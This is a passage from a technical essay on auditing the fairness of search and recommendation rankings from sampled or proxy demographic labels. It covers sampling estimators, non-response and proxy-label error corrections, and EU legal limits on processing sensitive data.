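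Tau measures only whether the estimates put systems in the right order. Aslam and Pavlu point out that estimates can do this and still all be wrong, if every system's estimate has the same error. An auditor who has to decide whether one system meets a standard therefore needs a low RMSE. Tau also counts a swap between two almost identical systems as heavily as one between very different systems, so Aslam and Pavlu checked which differences in search quality remained statistically significant when they used sampled relevance judgments. With about 200 judgments per query, 95% of the significant differences between pairs of systems were still significant, and with 29 judgments, 83% were.

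In the simulation, group membership is unrelated to relevance, so a system that ranks documents by relevance does not systematically rank one group lower. Its rankings differ in fairness mainly by chance. The simulation is a good test of whether the estimators work as the theory predicts, but not of how accurate they are when a group's members are concentrated near the bottom of the ranking, where weighted sampling collects the fewest labels.

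### Tests on books and TREC runs

The book data consisted of 100 recommendations for each of 5,000 users, with about 24 of each 100 books by women. One group is much smaller than the other, which is closer to what an auditor would face. Kırnap and colleagues computed the target from all the labels, but an evaluator who labels a sample would not have all of them. The experiment therefore tests how well the method estimates the ranking's side of the comparison when the target is already known. An evaluator who estimated women's share of the collection from 100 random books would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That error would shift every user's difference from the target in the same direction, so averaging over 5,000 users would not reduce it.

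Kırnap and colleagues measured the exposure of papers from advanced economies in TREC data from 10 systems and 635 queries, with about 7 documents per query. With lists this short, a 10% sampling rate gives less than one label per query. The approximation for the last bucket is also less accurate. If an evaluator labels two of the seven documents in a single ranking, the last document counts almost twice as much as it should. This has little effect on estimates of exposure, because a document in seventh place gets so little, but it would matter for estimates of a group's share of the list.

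The exposure of the advanced-economy group is also relatively easy to estimate. Few of the labelled papers came entirely from developing economies, so even a small sample will usually contain papers from the larger group. Estimates for the smaller group would have a larger error relative to its size. An evaluator also cannot get the smaller group's exposure by subtraction, because Biega and colleagues counted papers with authors in both kinds of economy towards both groups. Many of the track's documents lacked country data, so the "actual" exposure in this test can reflect only the labels that existed. Ten systems make only 45 pairs, so a single swap changes tau by 0.04.

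All three experiments assumed complete relevance judgments, which matters only for the relevance target. They also used only two groups. With more groups, each has fewer members, and samples more often miss a group entirely.

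## What the method offers an audit of a deployed system

The sampling plan and the estimators cover only the middle of an audit. Someone checking a live system must also capture what users see, decide what would count as fair, obtain the labels and work out how far to trust the result. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an online bookshop's search engine gives women authors a fair share of the top 30 places. The audit has six steps:

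1. Log the rankings. The auditor draws a random sample of real searches and saves each list as the user saw it, because the live system will change with new stock and new models. Kırnap and colleagues start from rankings they already have.
2. Fix the groups, the target, the cut-off and the comparison before collecting any labels. An auditor who chooses them afterwards can pick whichever gives the most convenient answer. The 2021 paper offers three targets and leaves the choice to the auditor.
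3. Compute each item's inclusion probability and draw the sample. The paper supplies this step in full. It also permits other sampling distributions, so an auditor who expects to find women's books low in the lists can sample the lower places more often.
4. Find the true label of every sampled item. This is left to the auditor.
5. Estimate the group's share or exposure. The paper supplies the estimators, but the auditor has to correct squared differences for sampling variance.
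6. Attach an interval, for which the paper has no method.

An auditor can get a simple confidence interval by splitting the logged searches at random into ten batches and drawing a separate label sample for each. The standard deviation of the ten estimates, divided by √10, is the standard error of their average. A 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors on either side of that average (the multiplier is above the usual 1.96 because ten estimates give only a rough standard deviation). The interval accounts for chance in the selection of both searches and labels, and calculating it requires no variance formula.

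### When a true label cannot be had

The method's central condition, which Kırnap and colleagues state at the outset, is that group labels are available at a cost. The auditor must be able to get a true label for any item sampled. This was always possible in their experiments because they hid labels they already had.

Authors can refuse to answer a questionnaire. Suppose women wrote 12 of the top 30 books, or 40%, and that 60% of the women and 80% of the men reply. The estimates will average 24% for women and 48% for men, however large the sample. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives women 33%, which is still below the true 40%. The weights correct for the known chance that the auditor selects a book, but not for the unknown chance that its author replies, which here differs between the groups.

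Such differences are likely. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that people may hide their gender when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the opposite sex, for fear of discrimination. Refusals to disclose gender would then be most common in the group that an auditor most wants to count.

The auditor can still limit the error that refusals could cause. Sampled authors who refuse also have known inclusion probabilities, so the auditor can estimate that they hold 28% of the places. Women's share is 24% if none of them are women and 52% if all of them are. That range includes the parity target of 50%, so this audit couldn't show that women are under-represented. Following up a random half of the refusals by other means would narrow the range. If everyone in that half replied, each could count double and the estimate would be unbiased again.

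Some items cannot be classified even when nobody refuses. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, asked three crowd workers to judge each person's race from a photograph and kept the majority answer. They dropped 6% of the chess players in one dataset, 4% of the company founders in another and 2% of the equestrians in a third because no answer had a majority. An auditor should record such cases separately from refusals and from books with no individual author, instead of combining them in a single "unknown" group like TREC's.

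Auditors also need to report how much the missing labels affect the result. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines this for prediction models, using US census survey data. It compares audits with missing labels to the same audits with complete labels. It also compares complete-label runs that differ only in their random seed. If missing labels change the result no more than a new seed does, their effect is hard to distinguish from noise.

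### When the target has to be estimated too

The corpus target must be estimated from a separate uniform sample, because the top-heavy sample contains only books that some search retrieved. If women wrote about a quarter of the books, estimating that share to within 2 percentage points takes about 1,750 labels. The variance of the estimated target adds to the variance of the estimated share it is compared with, which widens the interval and increases the bias of the squared difference.

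Using only the retrieved books as the corpus is convenient, but it builds the recommender's omissions into the fairness standard. In their test on book recommendations, Kırnap and colleagues took as their target the proportion of women among all recommended authors. If the recommender never suggested a book by a woman, that target would be zero and every list would look perfectly fair.

For the relevance target, an auditor with complete relevance judgments only needs to sample group labels among the relevant books. If the judgments are incomplete too, the auditor has to estimate how many books are relevant and how many of those are by women, and the ratio of the two estimates is slightly biased in small samples. The auditor also needs both kinds of label for the same books. Separate 10% samples of group labels and relevance judgments would overlap on only 1% of the books, so it is better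 to draw one sample and collect both labels for each book in it.

Relevant books that the search engine failed to retrieve are even harder to find. If 100 books in a collection of 500,000 are relevant to a query, a uniform sample of 1,000 will contain at least one of them about one time in five. The auditor would also have to repeat this process for every query.

### Proxy labels

An auditor who can't obtain true labels may use proxy labels, such as gender guessed from first names. These cover every item at almost no cost, but their errors do not average out.

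Ghosh and colleagues tested a fair-ranking algorithm using race and gender labels inferred by software. LinkedIn developed the algorithm to reorder search results so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the population. The data covered 3,251 chess players, 3,308 founders and 1,115 equestrians. The researchers used five inference tools, four based on names and one on faces, and measured the results against each person's declared gender and the race that crowd workers had perceived. For the chess players, one combination of tools made the ranking less fair than it had been before the reordering. The equestrian rankings came closer to the ideal on average, but some groups were still disadvantaged.

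This test covered repairing rankings rather than measuring them, but the labelling errors would distort an audit too. The tools tended to classify members of minorities as White. All five founders whom the tools labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian, so an auditor using those labels would have credited Hispanic men with exposure that went to others. Ghosh and colleagues advise against feeding inferred labels to fair ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

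Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, several of whom worked at Amazon, prove in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (2022) that an auditor cannot correct for errors in the proxy labels without further assumptions. They describe two ranking processes in which the proxy label marks exactly the people who score in the top half. In the first, the label is always right, so one group outranks the other completely. In the second, the label is unrelated to the true group, and the ranking is perfectly fair. An auditor with only scores and proxy labels would see the same data in both cases.

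They then show that either of two assumptions makes a correction possible. One is that the proxy's errors are unrelated to rank among people of the same true group. Let *u* be the chance that the proxy labels a man as a woman, *v* the chance that it labels a woman as a man, and *s* women's true share. The share that the auditor counts is:

counted share = s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u = u + s(1 − u − v)

The same holds for the top of the list and for the whole population, so subtracting one from the other removes the first *u*. The counted gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *u* − *v*), so the auditor divides the counted gap by that factor to get the true gap. With *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.2, a counted gap of 7 percentage points means a true gap of 10.

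The other assumption is that rank is unrelated to the true group among people with the same proxy label. This could be true if the ranking model uses inferred gender. Under this assumption, the proxy exaggerates the gap. If women are 30% of the population and the error rates are as before, 77% of the people labelled as women are women, and so are 9% of those labelled as men. The true gap is the counted gap times the difference between these shares (0.68), so a counted gap of 7 points means a true gap of 4.8. The same proxy data could therefore mean a true gap of 10 points or of about 5, depending on which assumption holds, and the auditor can't check that without true labels.

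Ghazimatin and colleagues tested the first correction on Goodreads authors, ranked by number of fans, and on about 2,900 English and German footballers, ranked by market value. Their models predicted gender from first names with 90% accuracy and nationality from surnames with 77% accuracy. Correction greatly reduced the errors on both datasets. Correction also usually helped under the second assumption, but for those tests they had built the ranking models to satisfy it.

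They also compared their corrections with weighted sampling on the footballers and on a dataset of employees. For exposure, weighted sampling was about as accurate as the corrections only at higher sampling rates, but this comparison leaves out the true labels that the corrections used. They trained the proxy on 60% of each dataset, measured its error rates on another 20% and audited the remaining 20%. For the footballers, this means they used roughly 2,300 true labels to audit about 580 people. Labelling those 580 directly would have given the exact answer. Corrected proxies are the better choice when true labels already exist for similar people, or when one proxy will serve many audits.

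That raises the question of whether error rates measured on one set of items hold for another. A classifier that easily recognises biographies of women athletes may miss more women physicists, so its error rates could change with the query. Jaenich and colleagues address this with a method from quantification, a field that estimates how common each class is without trying to label every item correctly. Its simplest correction solves the equation above for *s*:

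s = (counted share − u) / (1 − u − v)

The correction works when group sizes differ between the labelled and unlabelled data, as long as members of each group look the same in both. Search breaks that condition because the retrieved items are not typical of the collection. To fix this, Jaenich and colleagues run the same query on a separate pool of labelled items and learn the correction from the items it retrieves.

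They tested this on Wikipedia articles and 97 queries from TREC 2022, with a pool of 10,000 labelled articles. Their best version, KDEy, compares the full distribution of the classifier's probabilities instead of only its final labels. Its average error in a rank-weighted KL measure was 0.132 for location, 0.037 for gender and 0.129 for the age of the topic. Counting the classifier's labels gave errors of 0.212, 0.068 and 0.173. When they merged the groups into two for each trait and used a measure based on absolute differences, KDEy's errors were 0.012, 0.011 and 0.017, compared with 0.020, 0.014 and 0.028 for the 2022 corrections. Counting labels was not significantly worse than KDEy in that test, probably because the classifier was accurate enough.

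Proxies may be less accurate outside encyclopedias, because a book or a product listing may reveal little about its provider, whereas an encyclopedia article usually reveals its subject's gender or location. Jaenich and colleagues acknowledge that they give no measure of uncertainty and do not model self-selection, which would occur if the pool consisted of people who volunteered their data. They reject labelling by hand as too costly, but labelling a tenth of the 1,000 articles retrieved for each of the 97 queries would take at most 9,700 labels, about as many as the pool contains. They did not test weighted sampling, so nobody knows whether it or the pool is more accurate for the same number of labels. The pool is clearly better when new queries keep arriving, because they need no new labels. For a fixed set of rankings and reachable providers, sampling is safer, because it makes no assumption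 about a classifier's errors.

### Correcting proxies with a true sample

An auditor with both proxies and a random sample of true labels can combine them. Prediction-powered inference does this for missing outcomes. As *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* explains, it uses predictions on the unlabelled data to reduce the variance of an estimate from labelled data. Let *a* be 1 if a woman wrote the book and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be the proxy's guess at *a*. Adapted to a group's share and to unequal inclusion probabilities π, the estimate is:

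estimated p(g) = (1/*k*) [ Σ f over all top-*k* items + Σ (a − f)/π over the labelled ones ]

The first sum counts women according to the proxy. The second uses the true labels to estimate the error in that count. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the proxy is poor, provided the auditor has not trained the proxy on the same labels. Its variance depends on the errors *a* − *f* instead of on *a* itself, so an accurate proxy makes the estimate more precise.

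In the earlier case of 10 labels for a list of 100 books, with women holding 9 of the top 30 places, the 95% margin without a proxy was 0.44. If the proxy gets three of the 30 wrong, one in each block of ten, the margin falls to about 0.27. That is still wide for one list, and the uncorrected proxy would be off by only 0.03 if it missed one woman and counted two men as women. For the average over 50 lists with independent samples, using the proxy reduces the margin from 0.06 to 0.04. But if the uncorrected proxy made the same mistakes in every list, averaging would not reduce its error of 0.03.

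A poor proxy makes the estimate less precise. If women held only one of the 30 places and the proxy got three wrong, correcting its mistakes would add more variance than using the proxy removed. In that case, the auditor can multiply every *f* by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. The estimate stays unbiased, and a weight of 0 gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* instead fills in missing values with predictions, after recalibrating them using other data about each person. It is meant for cases where the labelled share of the data is close to zero, which the theory behind prediction-powered inference does not cover. Many medical datasets fit that description, but an audit that labels a tenth of the items does not.

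An auditor can also use proxies to choose the sample, labeling more of the items that probably belong to a small group so that the sample is less likely to miss that group. A wrong guess then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### Legal and ethical limits

In the European Union, the rules on using sensitive data to test for bias changed in July 2026. Article 10(5) of the AI Act had allowed developers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a new Article 4a in its place. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. Article 4a extends the permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations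 that use AI. (The Act calls developers "providers", a different sense from the provider of a ranked item.)

For the newly covered organisations, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. A search engine for job applicants probably meets that test more easily than one for novels. The article does not require them to look for bias. The duties for the first large class of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but developers of those systems may use the permission before then to prepare.

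Several conditions affect a sampling audit. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose. A planned sample fits this better than labelling everyone because it collects fewer sensitive records. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, which limits how far it can reuse labels in later audits. No other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this would stop a company from giving its labels to an outside auditor.

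Gender is not a special category under EU data protection law, so an audit of women authors falls under the ordinary rules for personal data. By contrast, Ghazimatin and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race or religion. A lender therefore can't collect the sample of group labels that the method requires, and has to rely on proxies.

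Auditors who are legally allowed to collect labels must still decide which ones to collect. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the options on a form determine which groups an audit can help, and that self-reported and perceived identity are useful for different questions. Airbnb, for example, uses perceived race to study discrimination by hosts, because hosts react to what they see. Ghosh and colleagues add that if people are reluctant to disclose their identity, or others could misuse the data, designers should consider whether to rank people by algorithm at all.

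Biega and colleagues ruled out gender labels for TREC 2019 because having to publish them raised ethical and privacy problems. A company can keep its labels private and release only the estimate, its margin of error and the sampling plan. Outsiders then can't recompute the result, and the company's own auditor can't either once the company has deleted the labels.
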